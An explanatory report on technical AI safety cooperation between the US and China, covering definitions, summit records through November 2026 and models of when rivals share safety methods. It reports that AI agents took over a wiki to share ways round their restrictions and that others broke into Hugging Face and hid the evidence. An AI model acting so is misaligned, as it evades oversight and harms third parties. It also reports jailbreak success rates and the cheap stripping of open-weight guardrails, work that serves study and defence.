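# Technical Cooperation on AI Safety Between Major Powers: Its Forms, Order and Preconditions

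## What counts as technical cooperation on AI safety?

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse, or behavior their makers never intended. Technical cooperation on AI safety means that people or institutions in different countries do some of that scientific and engineering work together, or at least coordinate it. Allies already do this. The British and American governments, for example, have jointly tested new AI models. Cooperation between rivals is rarer and harder. The United States and China both build very capable AI systems, and a failure or criminal use of a system made in one country can harm the other. Each therefore has reason to want the other's systems to be safe, but also reason to fear that helping will strengthen a competitor.

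### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Scholars of international relations and of management define these three words differently, and most other people use them interchangeably. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give each word one meaning.

*Coordination* means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, for example, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed that they wanted to guide AI towards beneficial uses, but they set up no joint effort to do so.

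*Collaboration* means working together toward a shared goal. For example, in 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested the safety of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Cooperation* is the general word for both.

The distinction between coordination and collaboration matters more between rivals than between friends. Governments that coordinate can each work at home and share only the results, but to collaborate they have to put people, software or models in the same place, where each side can learn things the other did not mean to reveal.

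Some safety work crosses a border without being cooperation. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported tests that the American company Anthropic had run on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic didn't need to ask Z.ai for anything, because Z.ai had already published the model. Such research on a rival's product is useful, but it requires no agreement and creates no relationship.

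### Technical work and negotiated rules

Bucknall and colleagues use "technical" to mean research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields, aimed either at making AI systems safer or at finding workable methods of governing them. The definition includes university research, companies' own research and joint projects between state institutes, but not discussions between regulators about how their AI laws are working.

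Technical cooperation on AI safety produces a measurement, a tool or a written method, which a state can use without promising restraint. Negotiations between governments over limits, such as which weapons may contain AI or how large a system anyone may train, do not count because they produce obligations.

Technical cooperation can support agreements on limits, because a limit is of little use if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests, and Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping to advance arms control agreements. Some cooperation is harder to classify because it is partly engineering and partly diplomacy, such as agreeing on a definition of "AI incident" or a common standard for judging a company's safety plan. Bucknall and colleagues count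 such protocols as technical, since they mostly record what specialists already know, but warn that drafting them is more vulnerable to political capture than research is.

### The technical vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model that qualifies in spring may no longer qualify by autumn.

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that build closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run, alter and test the model. Publication is hard to undo. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with another House committee, points out that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products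 without disclosing its origin. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the guardrails. The committee estimates that removing them from Z.ai's strongest model of September 2026 takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), an attempt by experts to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), or a comparison between people who do a task with the model's help and people who do it without (an uplift study). In other evaluations, the model works alone on a long task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one that uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model attempts a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly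 20 hours, and it is scored on how far it gets. The network has no defenders, so a high score shows that a model can attack a weak target, but not how well it would do against a strong one.

*Capability spillover* is a gain in AI performance that comes as a side effect of safety work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes it a better product, so a state that taught the method to a rival would be passing on both benefits. Spillover varies greatly between research areas, and Bucknall and colleagues base much of their risk analysis on that variation.

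*Verification* means checking whether a claim about an AI system, or about the machines behind it, is true. Assessment starts with an open question instead. In an example that Bucknall and colleagues quote, trying to discover what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting the developer's claim to have used a particular dataset is verification. Other claims might concern how much computing power a training run used or where a country's data centres are. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly, for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which is one of several possible methods of verification in the sense used here.

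### Why the United States and China

The AI systems that worry people most come from the United States and China, although many other countries study AI safety and some have capable testing institutes. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have mostly kept their models closed. In China, dozens of companies can build competitive models, and many of them publish the weights.

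As a result, in late 2026 the strongest closed models are American, while the best open-weight models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance that customers want, in a political report that argues for building one. Independent measurement supports this conclusion, at least for hacking skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

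Researchers usually measure the gap between the two groups in months, by finding when the leading models first reached the trailing model's score. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as an Anthropic model from February, and about as well on long ones as one from the previous November, which gives a lag of four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

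Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. CAISI put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3, which covers only hacking, is six to seven months. These estimates cover different models and skills, so they need not agree. Most of them also compare open models with closed ones, and are relevant to comparing China and America only because the leading open models happen to be Chinese.

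Tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, suggest that a model can catch up in everyday writing while it remains well behind in the abilities that matter most to security agencies. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had finished above Anthropic's flagship of a few weeks earlier in a popular ranking of text models, at a cost 40% lower. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published tests of its hacking ability, calling the results preliminary. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, which the best American models achieved about 20 times.

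The lag of some months in Chinese models is also less reassuring than it sounds. According to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 can build complete working cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability only five months earlier and had restricted who could use it. The House committee took this as evidence that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. Five months is not very different from six, but an ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release was now available to anyone with enough hardware.

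The gap may widen again. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and its Chinese competitor MiniMax combined. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship until the first quarter of 2027 or later, although the company released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

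### The forms cooperation can take

Bucknall and colleagues sort technical cooperation by subject. For a government deciding whether to take part, sorting it by what the other side would receive is at least as useful.

| Form | What the parties do | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of published methods | Each side shares safety research and written procedures that it is willing to make public | Words, sometimes with open software |
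| Incident reporting | One government tells another about a serious AI incident over an agreed line | Words, often urgent and sensitive |
| Comparable or joint testing | The parties run the same evaluations separately and compare scores, or test a model together | Test results; in joint testing also tools and access to the model |
| Joint research on verification | Scientists from both sides design methods for checking claims and try to defeat them | Tools: designs, code, prototype devices |
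| Mutual checking | Each side applies agreed methods to the other's real systems | Access to records, hardware or sites |

Exposure generally rises down the table, with exceptions such as incident reports. An incident report consists only of words, but a government that sends one admits to a failure and may reveal a weakness.

Cooperation on testing ranges from exchanging scores to testing the same model side by side. UK AISI publishes a software package called Inspect for running evaluations, which an international network of AI safety institutes has used in a trial exercise. Two rivals could each run a package like that on their own models at home and exchange only the scores. Testing one model side by side would require much more, and access would be unequal. American testers can download China's best open models, but the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers can examine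 them only as far as the companies that own them allow.

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse, but a state can agree to joint research on inspection methods long before it is ready to be inspected. Scientists from two countries could work out how to measure the computing used in a training run by practising on equipment that neither government considers sensitive. Using the method in a real data centre means letting in the other side's inspectors, who may also see the security systems, the type of hardware and its weak points.

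### Official and unofficial talks

All of these forms begin with talks, which diplomats classify by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as academics, company researchers and retired officials. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts.

Only official (Track 1) talks can commit a state, but officials often know less about AI than experts outside government. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this the "expertise-authority gap": companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the newest knowledge about the risks, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants regular channels between these experts and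 governments.

The American and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, until they set up the 2026 AI dialogue. Most discussion in the meantime was unofficial, as scientists continued to meet. At one Track 2 meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series, Chinese and Western academics singled out verification research as something their countries could do together. Unofficial talks are limited by more than their lack of authority. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and argues for meeting online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly without worrying that attending will make it harder to travel later.

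## What have major powers agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have a sparse official record on AI, covering six meetings from May 2024 to November 2026. They have not published a joint document devoted to AI, so what they agreed is known mainly from readouts, the summaries that each government issues separately after a meeting. Both governments have publicly accepted a commitment if it appears in both readouts, but if it appears in only one, the other government can easily deny it later.

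### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no joint work. According to the American readout, US officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese readout, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

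No second round of talks followed, and the two governments never gave an agreed explanation. The readouts suggest that part of the reason was that American officials wanted to talk about risk, while Chinese officials also wanted to talk about export controls, which Washington had said beforehand were not negotiable. Time was also short, because the United States held a presidential election that November and a new administration with its own China policy took office in January 2025.

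Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, but the commitment appeared in both governments' readouts, which makes it one of the better documented agreements. China's assent was the new element, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022.

The Lima statement covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but not the use of AI in the systems that inform that decision. A leader who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be complying with it. The statement also includes no way to check compliance.

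### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. Shedd, a former American intelligence official quoted by the risk-analysis firm Kharon, found it telling that the two sides issued no joint statement. The White House released its own text, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which says the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The outcomes Kharon highlights from that text are commercial: aircraft orders, farm purchases, and a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment.

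Some specialists thought an agreement on AI was within reach. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that China had good reason to support a protocol on "best practices" covering misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. But the Beijing summit contributed to the later AI talks mainly by putting another meeting on the schedule, when Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn.

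The United States and China put AI on their official agenda in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, held the talks at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part (Al Jazeera, *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). They discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). The United States proposed an alert system, which *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes as covering AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

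It is unclear whether the New York talks produced a written text. *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), an investment blog post relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported that Bessent had spoken of a written framework. This is weak evidence, and the official announcements a few days later contained very little that would have needed one.

China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but New York was the first dialogue under that mechanism. The subject had also moved between ministries. Security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva talks, whereas the officials who discussed AI in New York were there to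 negotiate tariffs and critical minerals.

This arrangement helps because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, but it also ties AI talks to the state of the trade relationship. The leaders extended the two countries' trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could lose the forum in which they began.

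### The Washington summit

After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages on AI together, and they are similar enough to suggest that officials had negotiated the wording.

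| Point | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

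The obvious difference is the name. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that surpass human beings. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but that the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in its own list. The difference doesn't matter as long as both terms cover the same systems, but it could if officials ever have to decide whether a particular system falls under the arrangement.

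The phrase "the next exchange" implies that the two governments counted an earlier one, presumably New York. On that reading, the 2026 AI dialogue had already met once, within the trade talks, before the leaders announced it.

Both governments left out nearly all the details needed to put the announcement into practice. They named no agencies, set no agenda beyond "risks and benefits", and did not define an incident. Wu's Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

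The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This is not directly about AI, but it is relevant because an AI failure that looked like a cyberattack might become a matter for the armed forces before it was raised in any civilian dialogue.

American officials set limits on the new forum within days. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump had said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China's public tone was warmer, as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

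### What Bessent added in November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue's agenda in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also described the incident channel as a direct line for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's released text, adds that each side would report incidents involving its own models.

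The remark about testing goes beyond anything in the September announcements. Exchanging testing methods would be full technical cooperation, since engineers on each side would learn how the other examines a model. But Bessent presented the exchange as an American expectation. China's public summary did not list testing or human control among the subjects of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Beijing may well have accepted both subjects in private, but it had not said so publicly before the leaders met again.

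### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, their third meeting that year. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but the report includes no agreement specific to AI.

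Bessent was more definite the next day, saying in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

These accounts are compatible, since human control of AI in general would include human control of its military uses, but they commit China to different things. Xi's words in the Xinhua report are a proposal about what both countries should do, and the report contains nothing about military decisions. Bessent reported a bilateral agreement on a specific subject.

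Bessent's wording also leaves the scope uncertain. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target. The last would allow this if a person had ordered the operation. Militaries care a great deal about this difference, and only an agreed text could settle which version applies.

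If China confirms the agreement, it would extend the Lima pledge from nuclear weapons to military operations generally. For now, the evidence for it is weaker than for the Lima pledge, which both governments recorded. The report of Bessent's interview also mentions "other safeguards" without naming any. The evidence for a reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is no stronger, since the phrase appears in neither Bessent's quoted remarks nor Xinhua's account.

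Trump and Xi remained far apart in their public positions on international AI rules. At the APEC meeting, Trump opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, although he accepted that the technology had harmful elements needing careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for coordination between the United States and China, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Bilateral work on testing or incidents fits both positions because it binds no third country and creates no international regulator. Common technical standards would be harder to agree on, since Washington could see them as the first step towards the global governance that Kratsios rejected.

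### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised that the dialogue would meet in November, but it is unclear whether it did. They had announced no separate date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met quietly alongside the summit. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue, and no English-language report had confirmed one by early December, though it is possible that only the Chinese-language press covered it.

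A missed date would be a poor sign but not a decisive one, because trade arrangements with more political backing have also moved slowly. The White House said in September that the Board of Trade had begun operating, but in Shenzhen the two sides still had not completed the tariff cuts it was set up to arrange.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Decisions on the tariff cuts and the truce are likely to take up much of that meeting. The G20 itself is unlikely to produce an agreement on AI, because the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern the technology.

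### Other pairs of powers

France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in May 2024, during Xi's visit to Paris. The declaration consists mostly of principles. Both countries supported safe and trustworthy AI, and each agreed to take part in the other's upcoming international conference on AI. The United States and China have yet to produce a joint text on AI. In February 2025, China and France signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

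Britain's best-known agreement with China on AI is the multilateral declaration from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which the United States also signed. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious harm and agreed to study the risks together. In 2024, the American and Chinese governments also supported each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. The American resolution, in March, was on safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one, in July, was on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The declaration and the mutual support at the United Nations were coordination rather than collaboration.

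China and Russia went further in their joint statement of May 2024, in which Xi and President Putin agreed to set up regular consultations on AI and to coordinate their positions on its regulation in international bodies. The agreement is partly an alliance against rules written in the West, and it does not show that the two countries are making each other's models safer.

The United States and Russia appear to have nothing comparable. They recently came closest to the subject in Shenzhen, where Trump, Xi and Putin issued a three-way declaration. The last of its four points, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*,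 note that the leaders set no time frame and made no arms control commitments. The declaration does not mention AI. The three leaders met on the same day that, by Bessent's account, the United States and China agreed to keep humans in military decisions, but they did not extend even the older pledge on nuclear launch to Russia.

### Statements, promises and working activity

Most of what major powers have agreed on AI so far consists of statements. The Lima pledge is the firmest of those between Washington and Beijing, because both governments reported it and its subject is specific. Bessent's account of Shenzhen would go further, but it needs Chinese confirmation. The French-Chinese declaration and the Bletchley text have agreed wording, though they commit their signatories to little.

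The promised mechanisms are the 2026 AI dialogue, the incident channel, and the memorandum on military crisis communication. The dialogue is the furthest along and has apparently met once, in New York. Public statements do not establish whether the incident channel is operating or who would answer a message sent through it. The exchange of testing methods ranks below these mechanisms because it is only something one government expects to happen.

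The American and Chinese governments have no publicly confirmed joint technical work on AI. They have not announced a joint model test, a shared evaluation or a research project, and nobody has reported the use of the incident channel. Some work could be secret, but governments often publicize cooperation that succeeds. In the list where it promised an AI dialogue, China's foreign ministry also reported that American and Chinese police had jointly solved several drug cases and caught dozens of suspects, but the AI entry contained only plans.

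## Why would rivals help each other make AI safer?

The American and Chinese governments will turn their plans for AI into joint work only if each expects to gain from it, though neither has to wish the other well. Most of the political argument is about whether making a rival's AI safer is worth the advantage a state may lose by helping.

### Reasons to help a rival

Harm from AI crosses borders easily. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that a person who uses a model to engineer a pathogen or attack a hospital network could live anywhere. In American government tests they cite, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. Anyone in the United States can download R1-0528, so Americans have a direct interest in how carefully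 DeepSeek works. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so better testing before release might achieve more than better safeguards. If the company found that a version was dangerous, it could decide not to publish it.

American AI failures also affect other countries. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of them took over a defunct German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, partly to share ways of getting around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hid the evidence. According to Xiao, an open model from Z.ai helped contain this intrusion.

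Terrorists and criminals who misuse AI threaten both governments, so neither loses ground when the other is better protected against them. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Bessent gave this protection as the purpose of the talks in May, when he said the two countries would work "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Xiao also considers preventing such misuse the most promising place to start.

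A small poll gives some support to that view. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate twelve topics for value and for the chance of progress. Non-state threats, biosecurity controls on models, weapons of mass destruction and nuclear risk rated highest overall. The former officials, who had negotiated with China, agreed that the work was valuable, but they saw better than even odds of a productive dialogue on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Kimmel found the respondents mainly through professional contacts, so the results show only what some experienced people think.

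A government may also help a rival because it fears a misunderstanding. Xiao warns that an AI system could issue a false alarm or launch an unintended cyberattack, which a rival could mistake for a deliberate attack. With little time and little trust, the rival might retaliate. Bucknall and colleagues compare measures against this danger with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory to make military behaviour more predictable.

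Rivals also learn about each other through talks, even if they sign nothing. A delegation finds out which risks the other side takes seriously, who is responsible for them and how good its testers are. Bucknall and colleagues list sharing costs as another motive, as in the International Space Station, but it is a weak one here because the United States and China can both pay for their own safety research.

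### When sharing pays

A self-interested state should share a safety method when

*fall in the yearly chance of a harmful accident × cost of that accident to the sharer > value of the advantage lost that year*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state can lower the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 3% a year by sharing a testing method with a rival, and that it would lose 1,000 units in the accident. Its expected gain from sharing is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units a year. Sharing is worthwhile if the rival's improvement reduces the state's advantage by 6 units, but not if the reduction is 15 units.

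The condition includes only harm to the sharer. If the same accident would also do 5,000 units of harm to other countries, the expected gain to the world would be 60, more than the 15 the sharer loses. A state that considered only its own interest would still refuse to share.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) derives a similar condition for a company that has found a dangerous capability in its own model. A public warning lets defenders repair vulnerable systems, but it also signals the company's progress to competitors, who may speed up. The company will warn only if the net fall in accident risk, multiplied by its own loss from an accident, is at least as large as the cost of reporting plus the competitive loss.

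Ding's condition also counts the accidents that a rival's reaction can cause, which the simple version leaves out. In one worked example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that speeds up in response raises it by 4. The rival does so after about 61% of warnings, which adds back 2.4 points on average and leaves a net fall of 0.6. If the rival sped up after more than 75% of warnings, warnings would make accidents more likely. In the invented example above, a reaction that added back half a percentage point would halve the gain to 5 units, less than a lost advantage of 6.

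In Ding's model, a company whose only benefit from warning is a lower risk of accident will warn only when doing so reduces the overall risk. A company that gains other rewards may warn even when doing so doesn't reduce the risk. Ding models companies, not states, but governments also have reasons besides safety to cooperate. Kimmel notes that they may want a dialogue because they need something to announce at a summit. A government in that position might agree to an exchange that safety alone would not justify.

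### Leaders, followers and uncertainty

The leader in a technology usually has more to lose by sharing. When companies in Ding's example find a hazard, 18% of the more advanced ones report it, compared with 28% of the others. A follower gives away less and may learn more about safety methods than the leader does. But a follower also worries that agreed limits would keep it in second place. Kimmel sees this in China's nuclear policy, where Beijing appears to want parity before it negotiates. A follower may therefore welcome an exchange of methods and refuse limits, while a leader may be tempted to do the opposite.

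The size of the gap between leader and follower also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is far behind, the follower waits until it has caught up before using the technology. If the rivalry is bitter and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for the lead. A leader would then gain most from a safer follower when it feels least able to help one. In the model, safety improvements can also partly undo their own benefit, because states may start using a dangerous technology once it becomes somewhat less dangerous. In the break-even condition, this shrinks the fall in accident risk and could even turn it into a rise.

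Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps for higher pay but with a growing chance of a setback. Players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The finding about position is tentative because the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, the result came from later exploration of the data, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas the accidents that concern rival states would hurt both.

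The leader in AI can misjudge the size of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates two measures that people often confuse: how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. Estimates that put Chinese models some months behind American ones use the first measure, so they do not show how many months the United States could devote to safety and still be ahead.

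Every term in the break-even condition is a guess. Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of a serious AI accident, and an official who expects the rival to ignore any help can reasonably put the fall in risk at zero. The damage from an accident is just as uncertain, and a small chance of a very large loss can decide whether sharing is worthwhile. If the accident in the invented example had a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the expected loss would be 1,900. The gain from sharing would rise to 19, enough to outweigh even the lost advantage of 15.

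The value of the lost advantage depends on what each side believes about the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, capture this with a quantity they call decisiveness, written *m*. Each state divides its effort between safety and performance, and a state with performance *k*₁ beats a rival with performance *k*₂ with probability

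*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

A performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20. In a more decisive race, giving up even a little performance lowers a state's chance of winning by more, so the state has a stronger reason to neglect safety.

In the same model, learning the truth about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut back on safety to win. Openness is safer on the whole, except when even a small lead is likely to decide the race. The paper gives examples of both effects from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in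 a hurry, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that buildup. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 gave the United States accurate information, and it started the space race. The gap between American and Chinese AI is narrow, so talks that revealed it precisely could do harm if both governments thought that a lead of a few months would decide the race.

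### The case against helping

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the fullest American case against cooperation in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI, and so treats safety talks as a way to win concessions on chips. The main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire adds that China distrusts arms control, has a poor record of complying with it, and could break an AI agreement without anyone being able to prove it.

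McGuire would therefore close the loopholes in chip controls and widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. In McGuire's view, China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries, and would keep to them because it expected to be caught if it cheated. McGuire would still hold talks, provided they covered only safety and not export controls.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race is dangerous because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. It favours a lead over China of 12 to 24 months and expects engagement to work best from that position. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from tighter controls on them, but others without that interest agree. Bessent said he doubted the United States and China would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. Research on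 races gives this view mixed support. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower far enough behind holds back, but a hostile follower only fairly far behind takes more risks than it would if it caught up.

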